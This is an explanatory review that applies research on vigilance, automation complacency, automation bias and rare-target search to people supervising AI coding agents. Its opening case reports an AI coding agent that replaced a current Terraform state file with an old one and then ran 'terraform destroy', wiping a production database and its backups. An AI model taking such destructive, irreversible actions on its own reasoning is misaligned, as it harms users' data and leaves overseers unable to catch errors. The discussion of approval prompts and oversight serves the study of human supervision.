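# Automation complacency and vigilance research applied to supervising AI agents

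## What it means to supervise a machine that rarely fails

Supervising automation means being responsible for work that a machine does largely by itself, and stepping in when the machine goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have examined this job since the 1940s. They studied radar operators first, then pilots, plant operators and drivers, and described several ways that capable people miss the failures they are there to catch. Many people now do a similar job supervising AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The supervisor is the person responsible for the agent's work, whether they watch it live, approve its steps or check the result afterwards.

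The job is hard because failures are rare. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands a day and one in a thousand would do damage. A supervisor who approves every command unread is right 99.9 percent of the time and lets through one damaging command every five working days. On the other four days, this supervisor gets the same results as a careful one, but faster.

### An evening with a coding agent

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes what followed step by step. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform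 relies on a "state file", a record of what it has already built, and his was still on his old computer.

To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the setup that already ran the course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep the two apart. He then let the agent run the Terraform commands that plan and apply changes. When a long list of new resources appeared, he stopped the agent and asked why, because the infrastructure already existed. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and had started to build everything from scratch. He cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

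Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, moved the archive to the new machine and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole production system. The agent then wrote that it would run `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. The reasoning seemed sound to him, so he let the command run. Then he opened the course platform and found it down. The database, with two and a half years of student submissions, was gone, and so were its automatic backups. Amazon support found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

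Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him on a software vendor's site, notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake did start the trouble, but it does not explain why a competent person caught the first sign of trouble and missed the next two.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

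Within about an hour Grigorev had done three different supervisory jobs, and he did not do them equally well.

When the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, his job was to approve or refuse a single action, and he consented by not intervening. Claude Code can also ask for consent explicitly with a permission prompt, which requests approval of a single action before the agent takes it. Users control how often they see these prompts by choosing a permission mode. Anthropic's documentation lists several, including a manual mode, a mode that accepts file edits and a mode that bypasses permissions. In "auto" mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on several paid plans, citing among other evidence an experiment in which paid testers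 approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Grigorev's one success came from watching live. He saw a long list of resources on the screen and found it odd, though no prompt had asked him about it. A person watching live has to decide when to step in, and can do so only while paying attention. The swap of the state file came later in the same session, and he mentions nothing in his account that would have drawn his attention to it.

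Opening the course platform was a review of finished work. A reviewer can take time to examine and test the whole result, but only after the actions that produced it are over. This failure was obvious, but others are silent defects, errors in an agent's work that no test, alarm or message reveals. A reviewer finds those only by looking for them. Some people rely on review almost entirely. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

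Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) divide the work differently. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work, and found four forms of oversight: a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. A priori control means configuring the agent before giving it a task, and co-planning means working out the plan with it. Both can reduce the number of errors to catch later. The older experiments, however, mostly concern catching errors once the machine is acting.

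*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that gives a legal division closer to the three jobs. She distinguished between approving an AI system's output, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, and examining an output after someone has contested it. She pointed out that the oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act is narrower, since it applies while the system is in use. The seminar's own definition of human oversight also emphasizes running systems. That emphasis fits coding agents poorly, because much of the checking happens after the agent has stopped.

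In the same report, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The three jobs differ in how much control and information they provide. Someone approving a command has full control over it but may see only a line of text and a stated reason. A reviewer can read the finished work and the trace (the written record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons) but cannot undo some actions, such as a permanent deletion. Someone watching live has both control and information for as long as they keep up with the agent.

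Intentions are a problem in all three. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. That person wants the task finished, as Grigorev wanted the duplicates gone, and every check delays it.

### Four ways to miss a failure

Missed failures look much alike from the outside. Human-factors researchers distinguish them by cause, and four of their terms matter most for supervising AI agents.

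People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. A radar operator, for example, might pick up a faint echo ten minutes into a watch and miss an equally faint one ninety minutes in. If the radar worked properly both times and the operator had no more reason to trust it at the end than at the start, the only difference is the time spent watching. Researchers have also reported the effect in work with modern automation, including the detection of computer intrusions, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control.

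*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual risk warrants, after it has proved reliable. A pilot whose autopilot has held altitude on several hundred flights may check the altimeter every few minutes instead of several times a minute, as he once did. He does this even at the start of a flight, when he is rested, so the cause is his experience with the autopilot and not the time he has spent on watch.

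The words about risk are the most important part of that definition, because a reliable machine does deserve less checking than an unreliable one. A user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Whether that counts as complacency depends on how often the agent still fails and how much harm its failures do. Older definitions described the person's state of mind. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on complacency in aviation, quotes one from ASRS, the American system for reporting aviation incidents, that refers to "self-satisfaction" based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Investigators can rarely establish self-satisfaction after the event. They can more easily count how often someone checked, though how often that person should have checked is a matter of judgement.

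Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Grigorev's trip to the old computer was one such task.

*Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation without weighing other available evidence. For example, a driver hears the navigation system announce a right turn and takes it, despite a no-entry sign in plain view. This can happen in the first minute of driving with a new device, before the driver has grown tired or gained any experience with it.

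Researchers disagree about where automation bias ends and complacency begins. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute two kinds of error to automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, attributes the first kind to automation bias and the second to complacency. This division suits agents better, because a supervisor needs different habits to catch a harmful command that the agent plausibly justifies and a problem that the agent leaves out of its final report.

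The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have been watching a task instead of doing it intervene more slowly or less well. Suppose the automatic controller of a chemical plant shuts down and an alarm sounds. The operator detects the failure at once, but he must then work out which valves are open and which way the pressure is moving. A colleague who had been running the plant by hand would already know. The operator lacks situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies" of automation is the classic account of the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem now applies to people who use agents.

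Some researchers group the four terms differently. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, whose 1997 paper Gawron summarises, classed all supervision of automated systems as out-of-the-loop performance and listed the vigilance decrement, complacency, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill among its consequences. Parasuraman and Manzey see complacency and bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The terms do overlap, but the narrower definitions are worth keeping because a remedy for one cause can leave another untouched. Half-hourly relief might restore the radar operator's detection rate but would do little for the pilot, who had cut back his checks before the flight began.

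Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart in a real case. Automation bias fits best, because the agent made a recommendation that he could have checked by asking Terraform for a list of what the command would delete. The out-of-the-loop problem fits too, since someone who had unpacked the archive by hand would probably have known which state file was in use. Complacency is possible, although he had watched a run go wrong earlier that evening. He had also been working for about an hour, late at night. He concluded that he had relied too much on the agent, which is consistent with nearly all of these explanations. An experiment can separate the causes better than one person's recollection can, by changing one condition and holding the rest constant.

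### When a finding carries over

The evidence on these effects comes mainly from four settings. Research on radar watchkeeping began in the 1940s with laboratory simulations. Aviation has supplied simulator experiments, accident investigations and thousands of incident reports. Bainbridge drew on process control, which means running chemical plants and similar installations. The most recent setting is driving, in cars that steer themselves while a person sits ready to take over.

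Incident reports come from working professionals, but nobody controlled the conditions. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor stood out as the main problem, most often because another task had distracted the crew. Laboratory studies are controlled but less realistic. In one that she reviews, 40 undergraduates supervised an automated system for two 40-minute sessions while doing two other tasks by hand, whereas a developer may work with the same agent every day for months.

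In another talk in the report by Langer and colleagues, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argue that many of the difficulties in overseeing AI that people now present as new have long been familiar. They are right that the older literature is rich and that people who build AI systems could use more of it. But people may still fail at two similar jobs in different ways. An effect found in one setting holds in another only if the conditions that produce it are present there, so whether a finding transfers has to be checked separately for each effect.

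The vigilance decrement occurs only when someone watches for rare signals over a long period. A user who starts an agent and leaves the room may miss every error it makes, but because they aren't watching, not because their vigilance has declined. A developer who spends an afternoon answering permission prompts is closer to the radar operator, but has to respond to every prompt, while the operator doesn't have to respond to an empty screen.

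Complacency research seems to apply more closely to supervising agents. Complacency requires a run of successes and something else to do, and people who use agents tend to have both. Research on automation bias is harder to apply. Agents give plenty of advice, but gathering the evidence against a wrong recommendation may take an hour, whereas the driver only had to read a sign. When checking takes that long, it is sometimes reasonable to accept the recommendation and use the hour for something else.

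The consequences of the out-of-the-loop problem depend on how much time a person has to regain situation awareness. A driver who has to take the wheel may have a few seconds to understand the road, so a lack of awareness could cause a crash. A developer who has to repair an agent's code may have a day to read what the agent wrote, so the same lack of awareness could delay the work by only a few hours. An effect can carry over in a weaker form, or at a different point in the work, when only some of its original conditions are present.

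Even if the conditions of agent supervision fully match those of earlier studies, the same effect is only likely, since something else about agents may offset it. Measurements of people supervising agents are stronger evidence, but they too need an explanation before anyone can act on them. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users answer prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The name suggests that users are tired, in which case a break should help. But users would also stop reading if they had learned from hundreds of harmless prompts that reading seldom changes their answer, and a break would not undo that learning.

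## Mackworth's clock test and the decline of attention over time

Vigilance researchers tested early on whether a break restores a watcher's performance. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay had to watch a screen for small blips throughout long flights. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

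### The clock test

Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the much simpler display he used in place of a radar screen. A 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and the participant had to report it. Shalev puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half hour. At either rate, at most one movement in a hundred was a signal. Signals typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in later laboratory work, according to Grier (2003), who adds that they may be even rarer in real work.

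The longest watch lasted two hours, and participants did best in the first half hour. Their accuracy then fell by about 10 percent and kept falling more slowly for the rest of the watch. Other laboratories found similar curves. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three of them from a 1963 review. In one, detections fell from about 85 percent to 75, and in the other two from around 70 percent to just over 50. A 1974 review by Teichner found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Shortening a four-hour watch to two hours would therefore do little good.

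Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. One group rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches, and their performance recovered fully. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A further group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but they did no better.

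Shalev attributes the effect of the telephone call to its motivating message, while Klein and Feltmate attribute it to the interruption. The danger-zone result supports Klein and Feltmate's explanation, because those participants also had a reason to try harder but nobody interrupted them. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins also supports it. He stopped his participants for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline.

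### Signal detection theory

Mackworth measured the share of double jumps that people reported. A person may fail to report one because it looked like an ordinary step, or because it looked slightly odd but not odd enough to mention. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, offers a way to tell these cases apart.

The theory sorts responses into four kinds. When a signal occurs, reporting it is a *hit* and staying silent is a *miss*. When no signal occurs, reporting one is a *false alarm* and staying silent is a *correct rejection*. The evidence the watcher gets varies from event to event, since an ordinary step sometimes looks a bit long and a double jump sometimes looks a bit short. On a graph, the evidence from ordinary events forms one bell curve, and the evidence from signals forms an overlapping curve further to the right. *Sensitivity*,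 written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal.

Suppose that ordinary events give 0 units of evidence on average and signals give 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the watcher reports anything above a criterion of 1. The table shows how the watcher's responses change if either the criterion or the sensitivity changes.

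| | Average signal | Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, with a higher criterion | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |

Someone who counted only hits would see the same decline in both cases. The false alarms distinguish them. To calculate sensitivity, researchers use the formula

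d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. At the start of the watch, 84 percent gives +1 and 16 percent gives −1, so d′ is 2. With the higher criterion it is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2, and with the lower sensitivity it is 0.5 − (−1), which is 1.5.

Demanding more evidence can be a sensible response to rare signals. If one event in a hundred is a signal, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a watcher does best by reporting a signal only when a signal would be at least 99 times as likely as an ordinary event to produce the evidence. In the example, that puts the criterion at 3.3, and the watcher catches about one signal in ten. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 1 again, and the same watcher, with the same eyesight, catches 84 percent of signals.

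Craig proposed in 1978 that watchers learn during a watch how rare signals are. At first they report more signals than there are, then gradually reduce their reports to match the actual number. In the 30 published studies he analysed, this adjustment explained much of the rise in the criterion. Craig was describing a change within a single watch, but rarity also affects people who are not on a long watch, as baggage screening shows.

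The arithmetic assumes that people can arrange evidence along a single scale and that they always act rationally. A review of vigilance research from MITRE, an American research organisation, questions both. The assumptions are more plausible when people judge the length of a pointer's jump than when they judge a shell command, which can look suspicious in several unrelated ways.

### What declines

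Two research teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963 and disagreed about whether sensitivity falls over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose and sensitivity stayed the same, although hits did not fall in their study. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Later researchers suspected that the pace of responding explained the disagreement, because Mackworth and Taylor's participants had to respond every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded at most about once a minute.

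Raja Parasuraman tested this suspicion in 1979. His participants listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. Others heard a tone every time and had to report when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the normal one. After every sound, participants rated how sure they were, and Parasuraman calculated sensitivity from the ratings.

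Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which almost certainly means that everyone's criterion rose. Sensitivity fell only in the group that judged loudness at the fast pace. In a second experiment, which used lights, sensitivity again fell only for people who had to compare what they saw with a remembered standard. Parasuraman concluded from these results and his survey of earlier studies that watchers lose sensitivity only when events come fast and the task loads memory. Klein and Feltmate are not convinced that memory is the reason. They suggest that the brain may respond less and less to a tone that hardly ever changes, whether or not the listener has to remember anything.

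In 1995, See and colleagues argued that this rule was too narrow, based on a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results. They compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.73 on a scale that allows for random variation. A faster pace made the loss larger in some kinds of task and slightly smaller in others. They concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than researchers had believed.

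In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek criticized how vigilance studies measure sensitivity (d′). Many vigilance tests are so easy that participants make almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely decrease, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that didn't occur. Suppose someone with a true d′ of 4 sees 200 ordinary events in each block. In the first block they catch 93 percent of signals and make one false alarm. In the last they are more cautious, catch 79 percent and make none. The formula can't handle a rate of zero, so a researcher might enter half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then drops from 4.1 to 3.6, although only the participant's criterion has changed.

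To show this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, some of the other words were lures that named creatures without four legs. The lures were easy to report by mistake and appeared as often as the targets. Sensitivity calculated from every response seemed to fall in both groups. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the fall disappeared but the rise in the criterion remained.

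Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination Of The Research And Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson and colleagues had misread earlier research, left out important parts of it and relied on an unusual task. Two of them, Hancock and Szalma (2019), then gave the task to 130 people in a laboratory. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, they reported the same results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The replication strengthens the finding for this task but can't establish that every earlier loss of sensitivity was an artefact, and Klein and Feltmate consider a wholesale rejection unwarranted.

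Both sides had mostly been arguing about two possible causes, a higher criterion for reporting a signal and lower sensitivity. A third is that the watcher briefly stops attending and misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated all three by varying signal strength. They plotted how often each of 99 young adults reported a signal at each strength, early and late in the watch. A higher criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, because people distinguish strong from weak signals less well. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes.

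The evidence for lost sensitivity has since weakened. A later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people with visual noise and a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, conditions meant to make a loss of sensitivity likely. The criterion rose and lapses increased, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues had already reanalysed another large dataset in 2022 and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. A 2026 conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also reported a higher criterion and no change in sensitivity.

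A rising criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement, and lapses of attention probably contribute too. Sensitivity may also decline in some demanding tasks, but many of the older measurements are inconclusive. Encouraging people to report doubtful cases might counter a rising criterion, but it would not help someone whose attention had lapsed when the signal appeared.

### Tired or bored

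These measurements don't explain why watchers change. One influential explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) supported this explanation in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They linked ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain to the decline in performance, and participants reported more distress when the task was harder. The National Academies review describes a study in which participants' self-rated fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch. People also rate the mental workload of vigilance tasks higher than that of mental arithmetic. These findings are good evidence that watching is unpleasant and takes effort, but weaker evidence that exhaustion causes the misses, because being bored and unable to leave is also unpleasant.

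The rival explanation is that the task demands too little, so watchers fall into a routine or their minds wander to something more interesting. In the version Thomson and colleagues proposed, mental resources don't run down, but people gradually lose control over where they direct them, so more and more go to daydreaming.

Grier, Warm and Dember tested whether mindless routine caused the decline in detection. They compared a vigilance task with one designed to make people act mindlessly, in which participants pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back only when a signal appeared. If mindlessness caused the decline, the decline should have been worse in the second task. Detection declined in both tasks, and participants found them equally demanding and stressful. These results count against mindlessness as the cause, though a person can find a task stressful and still daydream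 during it.

A study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, also favours depletion. In the 1970s, 48 men watched a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on it. Only the men with 16 aircraft responded more slowly to signals as time passed. If having too little to do caused the decline, the men with four aircraft should have slowed the most.

Other results are hard to explain by depletion. Mackworth's telephone call revived his participants at once, but a short call could hardly have restored what an hour of watching had used up. J. A. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed signals throughout. Jerison had people watch three displays and found a decline from the first signal. The National Academies review calls the effect of complexity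 "perplexing". Fisk and Schneider offered a partial explanation in 1981, when they gave people several hundred practice trials until detection became automatic. Those people's performance did not decline, while the performance of people who still had to think about each decision did.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will ever cover all the results, and the evidence supports them. The explanations lead to different remedies for anyone arranging supervision, since a tired person needs relief, while a person with too little to do may need something else to work on. A short interruption is the safest choice because it has helped in experiments, whatever the reason.

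### From the laboratory to real work

R. R. Mackie, who edited the proceedings of a 1976 NATO symposium on vigilance, doubted in 1987 that the decline is as large in operational work as in the laboratory. The FAA report cites earlier doubts from a researcher named Elliott, based on realistic sonar and radar searches.

One good reason for doubt is that the clock test removes nearly everything that keeps people engaged at work, such as colleagues and control over the display. Another is that most participants have little at stake and little practice. Researchers also sometimes change the task to suit the theory. Harry Jerison recalled that a colleague once advised modifying vigilance experiments to produce more false alarms, which the calculations need. Jerison replied that having almost no false alarms might be a feature of vigilance itself, and that changing this could remove what he wanted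 to study.

On the other hand, the research began with a decline in attention during real work, among observers whose lives were at risk. Johnson and McMenemy later found a decline in a fairly realistic setting, in which soldiers stood simulated sentry duty for three hours, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and firing at them with a rifle simulator. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets, and Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

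The size of the effect in ordinary work is still hard to measure. An experimenter knows when every signal occurred, but nobody had a list of the submarines that passed under an aircraft unseen, and a company seldom has a list of the mistakes its staff missed. The effect also varies by task. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found very little decline in a task that relied more on thinking than on perception. Supervising an agent also depends mostly on understanding what it is doing, so a large decrement in the clock test may not carry over.

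### The conditions behind the effect

The decrement is most likely when someone watches without a break, and breaks easily weaken it, as Mackworth's rest periods and Jenkins's half-minute interruptions show. It also depends on signals being faint or brief. Detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In one experiment, making all the sounds louder halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of the session. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all when a signal stays in place until someone notices it. Much of an agent's output stays in place. A developer can scroll back to a line that went past ten minutes ago, which a radar observer could not do with a blip, but the developer still needs a reason to scroll back.

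Clock watchers also had nothing else to do. Adding a second task doesn't necessarily help, since people who do two vigilance tasks at once perform worse than people who do one. Someone who turns to other work while an agent runs has a different problem, because they are no longer watching.

Finally, the watcher does not set the pace of events. Detection gets worse as ordinary events come faster, even when researchers keep the proportion of signals the same. It also gets worse when events come at irregular intervals, because watchers can no longer rest briefly between them. A developer who follows an agent's output live faces both problems because text arrives quickly and unevenly. However, a permission prompt stays open until someone answers it, so if people approve prompts more carelessly as an afternoon goes on, the pace of events is probably not the cause.

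## Rare targets in baggage screening and email

Like a permission prompt, an X-ray image of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for signals that soon disappeared. Screeners can take a longer look at any bag that seems odd, but they still miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

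Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, measured how often volunteers missed targets in artificial displays that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call the proportion of cases that contain a target its prevalence. They call the rise in the miss rate as targets become rarer the *prevalence effect*.

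### A short search is enough

The effect doesn't depend on how long people have been searching. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person searched 1,400 displays in blocks with different prevalence, averaging less than three seconds per display. The group that worked under the usual rules missed 10 percent of tools at 50 percent prevalence, 19 percent at 10 percent and 31 percent at 2 percent. Half of them started with the rare targets and half finished with them, and the order made no systematic difference. If time on the task had caused the misses, those who started with the rare targets should have found more of them.

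The effect also reverses within a session. Wolfe and Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall over 1,000 trials, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. The searchers' criterion for reporting a target rose as targets became rarer and fell as they became more common. At 98 percent prevalence, people made the opposite mistake of reporting targets that weren't there.

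People even adjust to the rarity of individual items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of a phone game in which players search simulated luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap may come from players not knowing what the rarest items look like. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the same players searched for common and rare items in the same game.

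Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read the same breast X-rays in their clinic, where cancers are rare, and in a test where cancers were common. The specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the test, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They doubt that results from very fast searches apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

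### The best strategy can miss most targets

When targets are rare, demanding more evidence can be sensible even though it means missing most of them, as in the clock-test example. Suppose a screener has the same sensitivity as that watcher, a d′ of 2, and checks 10,000 bags. The criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

criterion = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′,

where R is the number of harmless bags per weapon, divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With one weapon in every ten bags and equal costs, for example, R is 9 and the criterion is 1 + 2.2/2, or 2.1.

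| Bags with a weapon | Cost of a miss | Best criterion | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 793 of 5,000 (16%) | 793 of 5,000 |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 2.1 | 539 of 1,000 (54%) | 161 of 9,000 |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 5 of 9,900 |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 16 of 100 (16%) | 1,571 of 9,900 |

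The screener in the third row makes 95 errors, compared with 100 for someone who waved every bag through without looking. The screener in the last row makes nearly 1,600 errors but lets 74 fewer weapons through.

Missing 90 weapons out of 100 doesn't by itself show that a screener was careless. A screener with good eyesight and full concentration would miss just as many if the job treated misses and false alarms as equally serious. To judge the screener, a manager would also need to know how often they stopped harmless bags. An employer who wants the lower miss rate has to accept the 1,571 extra searches and the queues they cause. Demanding both few misses and short queues is unreasonable without also raising screeners' sensitivity, for example by giving them clearer images.

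Knowing that a miss would be terrible may not be enough to change the criterion either. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe explains that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Fleck and Mitroff told their participants to treat the tools as dangerous items and to resist responding "absent" automatically, but the effect still appeared. Incentives can help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that distributing rewards unequally made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

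Real searchers seem to change their criterion more than their sensitivity. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the criterion at low prevalence, about 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The average is probably too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

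They also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer who approves an agent's commands gets similar feedback each time a command runs without apparent trouble, but that feedback is wrong if the command caused a defect that went unnoticed.

The calculation may not explain all the misses, however. Fleck and Mitroff's averages for the group under the usual rules give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences. An ideal searcher with that sensitivity who weighted misses and false alarms equally would miss about 20 percent of targets at 2 percent prevalence, but this group missed 31 percent. The estimate is rough because the whole group made fewer than ten false alarms at each prevalence.

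### Undoing a hasty answer

Fleck and Mitroff thought the cause was haste. Someone who presses the "absent" key hundreds of times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. To test this, they let a second group of ten people press a key to reverse their answer to the previous display. After corrections, this group missed 4 percent of targets at 50 percent prevalence and 10 percent at both lower levels, so the effect largely disappeared. Before corrections, they had missed 27 percent at the lowest prevalence, about the same as the group that couldn't correct its answers. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses, and nobody told them when they were wrong.

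Response times in the other group supported the same conclusion. People responded 231 milliseconds faster in trials before a miss than in trials before a hit, and they slowed down right after a miss, as if they knew they had made a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action rather than perception, and that screeners should be able to rewind the conveyor belt.

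Later work by Wolfe, Van Wert and colleagues limited that conclusion to easy searches. When people looked for guns and knives in realistic images of luggage, letting them go back to the last bag did not remove the effect. In summarising this research in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) likewise write that hasty responses explain the extra misses in simple searches with few items, but that in harder searches neither letting people correct an answer nor making them confirm it solves the problem.

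Eye tracking helps explain why. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10 percent of displays. Under ordinary conditions, people missed 32 percent of targets, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked directly at the target. An undo key can't help when people don't know they have missed something. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects per image as prevalence falls.

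The two sides were therefore mostly studying different errors, and both kinds occur. If the action is reversible, an undo button would help a developer who approves a command and realises a second later what it does. It would not help a developer who never read the dangerous part of the command.

### Rare attacks by email

All of these experiments involve finding an object in a picture. Judging an email is closer to judging a command, because the reader has to work out what the text means and what its sender wants. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails containing sensitive personal information in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about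 the same amount, so going from 2 percent to 1 would lower it as much as going from 20 to 10.

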